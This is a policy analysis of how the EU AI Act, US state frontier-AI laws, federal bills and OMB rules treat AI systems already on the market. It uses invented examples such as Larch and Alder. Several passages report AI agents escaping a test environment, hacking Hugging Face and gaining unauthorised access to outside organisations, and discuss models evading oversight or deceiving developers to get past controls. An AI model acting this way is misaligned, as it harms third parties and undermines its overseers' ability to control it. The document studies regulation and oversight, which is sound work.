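A significantly changed system counts as new and must undergo a full conformity assessment. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider, so a retailer that adds video analysis to its tool takes on duties it may have no staff to carry out. EU product rules normally let a company reuse tests of the parts that a change did not affect. An exempt tool would need more work because it would have no earlier assessment to build on.

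This gives vendors a reason to avoid improvements. Suppose Kestrel's vendor discovers that the tool gives women lower scores and that retraining could fix this. Retraining might change the results enough to end the exemption, and the vendor would then have to pay for full compliance to sell a fairer product. Customers' complaints and discrimination law may still lead it to fix the tool, but a rule that kept the exemption for changes that only reduce risk would remove the conflict.

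Clear guidance could settle many of these questions. The act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to the European Commission's page *Article 96*. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still developing them. CERRE suggests listing changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical devices does. That guidance is a close precedent because it covers older devices that may stay on sale until their makers change them significantly. But those devices had certificates under the previous law, so inspectors have a record to compare them with. For exempt AI, the Commission might have to ask providers to file a description of their system at the cut-off date, which would cost much less than full compliance.

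### The loophole objection

In an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" and "a weak spot." He warned that the timetable created "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially riskier systems, because they face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, told Soares that a hiring tool launched before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely.

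Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expects that a large share of the high-risk systems launched before the deadline will never have to comply. The digital rights network EDRi objects to the delay itself. Its *AI Omnibus deal* points out that companies can deploy potentially harmful systems for longer without the act's safeguards.

Supporters of the amendments have mostly defended the delay rather than the exemption. The parliamentary committees that backed the delay by 101 votes to 9 wanted clear dates and more use of AI by European companies, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The best official defence of the exemption is still the need for continuity, given in the 2024 recital. Without the exemption, a hospital or employer that bought a lawful system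 in 2026 might have to switch it off because its supplier had gone out of business or would not pay for an assessment.

The concern about continuity is reasonable for systems already in use, but much less so for new sales of an old model. It also does not explain why the exemption ends in 2030 for a welfare office but has no end date for a bank. An end date for private systems would give their users several years to find a replacement.

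A better reply to the loophole objection is that the exemption may be of little use to a vendor whose product changes often. A company could rush out a basic version of Kestrel in November 2027, but could not then improve it much without complying. Large customers may also demand proof of compliance whatever the law requires. The race to market that Lagodinsky fears is therefore more likely for software that can run unchanged for years, such as a program that marks standardised exams. Nobody has published figures on how many high-risk systems fall into each group.

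Exempt systems are still subject to data protection law, and employers that use them are still liable for discrimination. But exempt vendors do not have to produce the documentation and logs that the AI Act requires, which would make it easier for a rejected applicant who suspects bias to bring a case.

#### The role of lobbying

Critics attribute the delay to industry pressure. Soares cites an analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. Vranken described one consultation on AI policy with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and asked for "bolder" changes, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays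 full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

These figures show that companies had better access, but not that access decided the outcome. The standards really were late, as the data protection authorities partly accepted. Lobbying in 2025 also cannot have created the private exemption, which was already in the 2021 proposal. But it may help explain why lawmakers moved the cut-off date along with the duties, since the consultations included the companies that gain from the later date and few of the people their systems will assess.

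### Practices the act bans outright

The exemptions do not cover the practices that Article 5 prohibits. Since February 2025, for example, the act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies even if a company bought the system in 2019. The Article 5 bans also apply to AI in the border and police databases.

The July 2026 amendments banned AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, which left just over four months after the amendments became law to bring existing systems into compliance. They cover tools made for the purpose, and general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

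Checking those safeguards is difficult. An inspector has to try many ways of getting around them, then judge whether the provider's filters and training match the current state of the art. Despite this difficulty, existing image generators did not get a long exemption. Lawmakers gave them four months because they considered the harm severe. Many providers can also comply fairly easily, by blocking the images without withdrawing the rest of the service.

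## General-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

Existing image generators had four months to comply with the AI Act's new bans. General-purpose models already on the EU market got two years to meet a separate set of duties. Private hiring software has an exemption with no end date, even though a program that ranks CVs is much easier for an outsider to examine than a large language model.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers must also write technical documentation, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and meet certain conditions. That exception does not cover the most advanced models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and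 protect them against cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for some large language models, C ≈ 6PD, where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold.

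These duties began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of later models must comply from launch, which includes publishing the training summary, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. But the Commission could not enforce any of the duties until 2 August 2026, so a provider that neglected them for a new model in the first year broke the law without risking a fine. The exemption therefore shields old models from enforcement for only one year longer than new ones.

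### Four months to mark AI output

In an invented example, a developer launched a model called Larch and a chatbot together in the EU on 10 May 2025. The developer has until August 2027 to meet the duties for general-purpose models. Because the chatbot generates text, Article 111(4) gave its provider only until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as AI-generated.

The original act gave existing systems no extra time for marking. In its proposal to amend the act, the Commission set a deadline of 2 February 2027, which lawmakers then moved two months earlier, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The extra time applies only to the machine-readable marks that providers must build into their systems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, citing the law firm Morgan Lewis). Companies that publish deepfakes had to label them from 2 August 2026, however old their software was.

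The work required to change a system probably explains much of the difference between four months and two years. A provider can often add a mark to a finished image or sound file without retraining the model that made it. OpenAI adds a record of origin and an invisible watermark to files, and by August it had extended these methods to audio. It planned to cover text once standards matured. Methods for marking text were therefore less developed, but text generators got no more time than image generators.

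Marks on AI output are also easier to audit than a model's training, because an inspector with the right detector can test samples. The short deadline therefore fits both explanations, and it is impossible to tell from these two rules which one mattered more.

### When an updated model is still the same model

Developers usually begin with pre-training, a very large training run that builds a model's general abilities, and then use smaller amounts of training to improve it at particular tasks. They keep updating the model after its launch, so an exemption for "existing" models needs a rule about which updates create a new model.

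Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run starts. Any later work on it by the provider, before or after launch, counts as part of the same model. The guidelines also state that the two-year period covers old models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Updates therefore do not end this exemption, whereas modifications can end the one for high-risk systems.

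Suppose Larch's developer makes two more releases:

| Release | Origin | Launch | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Pre-training run in 2024 | 10 May 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Larch 2 | Larch with months of further training | 20 January 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Birch | New pre-training run | 5 May 2026 | 5 May 2026 |

Larch 2 could be better than Birch at writing software or finding security flaws and still have fifteen months longer to comply. The deadline doesn't depend on the product's name, so Larch 2 would have the later one even if the developer had sold it as an entirely new model.

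The Commission chose this broad definition because it found it hard to tell one model from another when developers distil models (train one to imitate another), compress them and merge their parameters. That difficulty has therefore widened the exemption. But the Commission does not seem to have chosen the definition to help providers of old models, because it also adds to the duties of providers of the most advanced models, who must assess risks during development as well as after launch.

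The rule is stricter for companies that modify another developer's model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidelines, such a company can become the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larch, which was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Larch's own developer could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations for further training without creating a new model.

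A customer cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether a release came from an old pre-training run. The AI Office has somewhat more information, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and they are supposed to estimate whether it will before a large run begins. A very capable "update" with no matching notification might prompt the office to ask for the training records.

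The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the act. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions, including how duties shift when another company modifies a model, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### What providers of old models need not do

Suppose Larch's developer collected text from millions of websites in 2023 and later deleted its records of which sites it had used. The developer cannot now write a complete training summary. If using some of the text breached copyright law, the developer could remove that text's influence only by retraining Larch without it or by "unlearning", altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

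The guidelines excuse providers of old models from retraining or unlearning if this is impossible for actions already taken, if some information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and training summary. This excuse has no end date. Larch's developer must publish a summary by August 2027 if the model is still on the market, but the summary may have permanent gaps.

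The Commission excuses providers from work they cannot reasonably do, partly because of cost and partly because some of it is impossible. Retrofitting Larch by repeating its pre-training run would cost about as much as building a new model, and a deleted list of websites cannot be recovered at any price. Missing records also make an audit harder, but that is not why the Commission excuses providers.

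Missing records can't explain the two-year period itself either, because a developer that kept complete records gets the same two years as one that deleted everything.

The difficulty of auditing matters more once a provider claims that records no longer exist or would be too burdensome to find. An inspector may struggle to tell whether the records are gone or the provider would rather not search for them, and the provider is the first to judge how burdensome a search would be. The written justification at least gives the AI Office a specific claim to question.

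The Commission promises leniency to new models as well as old ones where it openly accepts that models are hard to audit. In its guidelines, it notes that outside evaluation of models is a young field whose methods may be inconsistent at first, and says it plans to take this into account in enforcement. It also promises "particular consideration" to companies launching their first model with systemic risk. The postponement of the high-risk rules followed the same pattern.

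### Whether the exemption outlives the model

A developer may withdraw a model before its two-year exemption ends. Suppose Larch's developer withdraws every version on 10 November 2026, eighteen months after launch. By then the duties will have applied to new models for fifteen months, but Larch's deadline will still be almost nine months away, so its developer will never have to publish a training summary for it. If the developer instead kept Larch on sale until December 2027, it would have to comply for the model's last four months on the market.

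A model launched before August 2025 never has to meet the duties if it is withdrawn from the market before August 2027. One launched in August 2023 could therefore be on sale for almost four years without complying.

Larch's two-year exemption could be as generous as the twenty years a European cash machine can get, relative to how long each stays in use. The cash machine's exemption lasts at most for its economically useful life, and Larch's would cover its whole commercial life. If developers replace most models within two or three years, an end date affects them little, because few of the exempt models will still be on sale by then.

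Legally, the exemption does not pass to a successor. Birch came from a new pre-training run, so it had to comply at launch whatever happened to Larch. But Birch may have been trained partly on Larch's output, since developers often use an older model to generate practice problems or sample answers for a newer one. Even if Birch's training summary accurately listed Larch's output as a source, readers would still not know what Larch was trained on, so the gap in Larch's records would also limit what outsiders could find out about Birch.

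A developer's count of training compute can also fail to reflect what a model learned from another model. The guidelines let developers who distil a model leave out the parent's training compute. A small model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train would therefore fall below the systemic-risk threshold even if it had learned from Larch, which was well above it. The developer must still count the operations Larch used to generate any unpublished training text. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to notice that the small model was unusually capable.

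### The baseline clause in the Code of Practice

An old model can also affect the checks on later ones through the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out how developers should assess systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The chapter also eases some checks on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

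A developer normally gives independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning the model writes out before answering. This access is not required for a similarly safe model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that such a model is also exempt from the independent evaluation the code otherwise requires. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework or its report on the model.

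The relief applies to each risk separately, so a model might qualify for it on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. A new model qualifies only if its developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on quick benchmark tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

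The code's reason is proportionality, in that developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". If a company tested a model thoroughly in March and releases a cheaper, slightly weaker version in May, a second round of outside testing will probably reveal little, and the evaluators could use the time to test something more dangerous.

This reasoning assumes that somebody assessed the reference model properly. A model can become a reference by completing the code's full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the safety chapter appeared in July 2025 can qualify without it. Its developer must have sufficient knowledge of the model, and there must be no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If few outsiders tested an older model, there may be no such grounds only because nobody looked. In this case, being hard to audit helps an existing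 system, because a lack of evidence counts in its favour.

#### A baseline that remains after the model has gone

None of the conditions requires the reference model to still be on sale. Larch was on the market before July 2025, so it can qualify. Suppose its developer launches another model, Rowan, in 2028, more than a year after withdrawing Larch. If Rowan scores no higher than Larch on biology and the other conditions hold, Rowan can skip outside evaluation for that risk. Rowan would be compared with a model that the public can no longer use and that never had to pass the code's assessment. Larch's exemption ended when it left the market, but its level of capability would still count as acceptable.

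One defence of a baseline is that refusing a capability achieves little when people can get it elsewhere, but this applies only if Larch or a comparable model is still available. A better defence is that if millions of people used Larch for eighteen months without serious harm, that is some evidence about Rowan's safety. This evidence is weaker for rare disasters than for everyday misuse, and weaker still if Rowan can control tools that Larch could not, although the code tells developers to consider such differences.

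Small increases could also accumulate. The developer still has to complete the code's risk assessment for Rowan, apart from the steps it may skip, so Rowan can become a reference for the next model. If each model may score one point higher than its reference, and the developer always uses the latest model as the reference, the fifth model after Larch could score five points higher than Larch without any outside evaluation. Comparing every model with Larch would prevent this.

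The code contains several safeguards. Developers must leave a safety margin for measurement errors. They must also justify each use of the clause in their report to the AI Office, which could therefore notice a chain of this kind. If a reference model loses its status, the developer must act within a set time. In these comparisons "model" means a single version, so Larch 2 cannot become a reference just because the original Larch was on sale before July 2025. The code is stricter here than the Commission's guidelines, which give both versions the same exemption.

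The clause does not cover a model that clearly surpasses its reference model, so it cannot exempt a new level of capability. It mainly lets developers treat what their models could do in mid-2025 as a baseline.

Existing developers benefit most. Under the code, a company can use its own models as references because it is presumed to know enough about them. The company can use another developer's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A newcomer with no model from before July 2025 will seldom have that information, so it must arrange outside evaluations that an older rival can skip. Stavins found a similar advantage for existing factories. The rule is also evidence against the idea that opacity leads to regulatory relief, because a rival's closed model is too opaque to serve as a reference.

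Under the code's second baseline clause, which covers security, a developer need not take the code's measures against theft if its model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief could download the better model instead. This exemption covers more models each time a more capable one becomes freely available.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and have a model recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

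The AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and planned to use its formal powers where discussions fell short. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which could help with duties that outsiders cannot easily check.

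Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. A model from Anthropic, another American developer, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

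On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

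Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover these incidents because it excludes research and testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research before launch, but the Commission's guidelines include development before launch in a model's life. The two can be reconciled for a model that later goes on sale. A model that its developer never releases may remain outside the act's scope, which is different from receiving a transition exemption.

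The Commission was still gathering facts in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine and that various investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a slow investigation would not automatically let a provider escape a fine.

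In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the EU to use its full range of powers. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. For example, developers estimate their own compute against the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30 percent. A developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.15 × 10²⁵, and a model above the threshold would appear to be below it.

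## Frontier AI laws in the United States and models that cannot be recalled

California, New York and Illinois each define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the 10²⁵ threshold for the EU's strictest duties on general-purpose models. Most duties under these states' laws fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

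None of the three laws has a clause exempting models released before a cut-off date. Whether they cover an older model depends on what triggers each duty. A company takes on some duties by being a developer, and others only when it releases a model.

All three are law, but only California's is fully in force. Its SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed a heavily amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)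 notes that its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later.

### What sets off each duty

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework applies to the developer's frontier models, including those it has already released.

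The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use much of the same wording.

| Duty | What sets it off | Does it cover models already deployed? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | An incident involving any of the developer's frontier models | Yes |
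| Send officials summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Being a large frontier developer | Yes, if the company also uses them internally |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Making a statement | Yes |
| File ownership and contact details (New York and Illinois) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Yes |
| Commission a yearly audit (Illinois) | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
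| Publish a transparency report | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | No |

The transparency report is the only requirement that doesn't cover models already deployed. Every frontier developer must state in the report what the model is for and what restrictions apply to its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that released a model in California on 20 December 2025 never has to publish this information for that model unless it changes the model substantially, while a company that released a similar model two weeks later had to publish it at launch. The older model therefore has a transition exemption with no end date, although no clause grants one.

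The exemption probably makes little difference. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. The exemption makes even less difference in New York, because a developer that released a frontier model in California during 2026 already had to publish a report on its website at the time.

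#### Who decides when a model has changed

None of the three laws defines a "substantially modified" model. Each requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report. AI developers can therefore write the first definition themselves, whereas owners of coal plants had to persuade the EPA that their repairs were routine.

A developer could define "substantially modified" narrowly and release a series of updates under one old report. The definition would be public, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer did not follow it, but a vague definition is easy to follow. An official who thought the definition too narrow would have to argue that it did not meet the law's own standard, which is the same phrase.

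The states count the compute from a model's original training run plus any later training by its developer, so their laws cover some models that the EU's exemption would protect. Larch, the invented model from the EU example, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it is not a frontier model under these laws. If its developer used another 7 × 10²⁵ operations for further training, the total would reach 1.06 × 10²⁶ and Larch would become a frontier model. The developer would then have to publish a transparency report when it released the new version, whereas under the European Commission's guidelines Larch would keep its later deadline after the same update.

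Outsiders cannot easily check such totals. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

#### Filings, fines and audits

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers operation, it applies to every hosted model already on sale. However, the statement lists only the company's owners, office locations and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

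For most other violations, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million in California. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Members of the public cannot sue a developer for failing to publish a report, although a blind resident can sue over an inaccessible government website. If an attorney general chose not to act, developers would in effect be excused from these penalties without any change in the law.

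Illinois does the most to address the difficulty of auditing. Under the Senate's version of SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can forbid copying. The developer cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

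These audits do not establish that a model is safe. Developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor may find that a company has faithfully followed a weak one.

Existing developers also have more time to prepare than some later ones. They got almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit duty in January 2028, while a company that first qualifies as a large developer in 2029 will have 90 days. Later companies will have had years of notice, so this difference is easier to defend than the one between old and new coal plants. Illinois also gave auditors a legal right to the material they need and delayed the start for everyone, rather than exempting older models because they were hard to check.

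### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders can at least send questions to a public chatbot, but they cannot test a model that only its developer's staff use. If being hard to audit led to long exemptions, these internal models should have the longest.

Suppose a developer trained a model called Alder with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has used it since October 2025 to write research code, without releasing it. The three state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they do not count access given mainly for development or evaluation. Alder's developer therefore never has to publish a transparency report. But Alder still counts as a frontier model because the definition depends on training, so most of the other duties apply even though the company was using Alder before any of the three laws took effect.

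The developer's framework must cover the risks of using Alder internally, including the risk that Alder gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree. All three states keep the summaries confidential.

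Developers must also report incidents that occur during internal use. California allows them 15 days and New York 72 hours, as does Illinois (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke out of a test and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, the developer might not have to report it. It would have to if the agent had deceived the developer to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

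A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. It asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, whether internal or public. The states do not require an outside check before internal use. Officials see a developer's summary of its own assessment, and until Illinois's audits begin, no outsider has a right under these laws to see much more.

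The state laws thus regulate internal models more lightly than public ones, but they do not exempt existing models from the rules on internal use. Secrecy affects how much officials and the public learn, but not when the duties start.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

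| Proposal | Status | Check before release | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill, not law | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, not law | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Government safety standards, for internal use as well | Government evaluators inside the companies |

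Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it, explained that this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed the revision.

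Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. A rule that requires approval before release does not, by itself, cover models released before the rule starts. An older model could stay on sale without approval while a slightly safer competitor waited for a licence. To avoid this, a licensing law needs a separate clause that makes developers of existing models apply by a certain date.

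Other powers do not depend on when a model came out. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that under the July version of FRONTIER, the government could suspend a model's development or deployment. A suspension of deployment could take a model off the market after years of use. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability depends on the harm, so developers would have a reason to fix or withdraw old models as well as test new ones.

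The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models, including one like Alder, before a company used them internally, which no state requires. The government could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities.

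Most of these measures would start 18 months after the act became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the measures would begin in September 2028. Models released or used internally in the meantime would miss the pre-deployment test, much as the EU's postponement let more high-risk systems qualify for an exemption. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. This reduces the danger, but the government would have to know that something was wrong.

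The administration is already acting ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That is very little time to give outsiders access to some of the world's most opaque systems.

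### The government's own AI

The three state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois also define a developer as a non-governmental body, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not count as a developer.

The White House budget office, OMB, sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. One example is a system that recommends whether to grant someone disability benefits. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, keep a human in charge and give people a way to challenge decisions.

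The memorandum gave agencies one year, until 3 April 2026, to comply, and it covered AI they were already using. An agency had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. A European welfare office has until August 2030 to make its existing AI comply with EU rules. The American systems were also state-run, and in many cases people depended on them just as much, so neither being state-run nor having people depend on it can be enough to earn a system a long exemption.

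Part of the difference is that the memorandum requires less than the EU's act, and that OMB was instructing agencies that report to the same president as it does. Agencies had also had time to start, because an earlier version of the rules set a deadline of December 2024, with extensions of up to a year.

An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must track these waivers and report them to OMB. Being hard to audit is not a ground for a waiver, but an agency that doesn't understand a system well may find it easier to believe that changing it would disrupt its work.

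The memorandum does not apply to AI used as part of a national security system, such as one that supports intelligence work or controls weapons. This exclusion has no end date and covers both existing and future systems. The EU's act has a similar exclusion, also based on a system's purpose rather than its age. If an agency used the same language model to sort benefit claims and to analyse intercepted messages, the OMB rules would cover only the first use.

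### Why nobody can recall open weights

A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. If a state required a new filter to block help with biological weapons, the company could install it on its servers. Once a company has published a model's weights, though, other people have copies on their own computers that the company cannot change. It can release a safer version, but the people the filter is meant to stop are the least likely to install it.

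The state laws cover the publication of weights. They define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a developer must publish its transparency report by the day it posts the weights. Its legal duties continue after that, but the developer can do less. For example, it must report critical safety incidents, but it may never learn about one that happens on someone else's computer.

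People who modify a downloaded model mostly fall outside these laws. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a model to pass the 10²⁶ threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and trains away its safeguards may need less than a thousandth of that computing power. The changed model could be much more dangerous than the original, but nobody would have to publish a report on it.

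In July 2026, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It is not law. A developer could meet this requirement fairly easily for models it hosts, but it can't shut down copies it doesn't control. If the requirement applied to published weights, developers could comply only by not publishing them, which is no longer possible for models already released.

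This is a de facto exemption with no end date, and a legislature cannot repeal it. A government can still forbid companies from using or hosting a model, which would remove it from most visible products, but it cannot find every private copy.

This exemption exists mainly because the retrofit is impossible, not because the model is hard to audit. The retrofit would still be impossible if auditors understood the model perfectly. Open weights are in one respect easier to examine than a closed model, because any researcher can run them, look inside them and repeat somebody else's test, though the training data may remain secret and nobody can monitor all the uses.

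#### Chinese models in American companies

A report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees describes the same problem for companies that want to remove a model. American businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). These businesses include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

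Deleting a model file takes seconds, so most of that time would go on adapting the systems built around it. Suppose a delivery company has trained a Chinese model on its own customer messages and connected it to its refund system. A replacement would make different mistakes, so the company would have to repeat the training and test every connection. It would first have to find every copy of the old model, including any inside software bought from other firms. Organisations preparing for the year 2000 often found that they had no reliable list of their programs.

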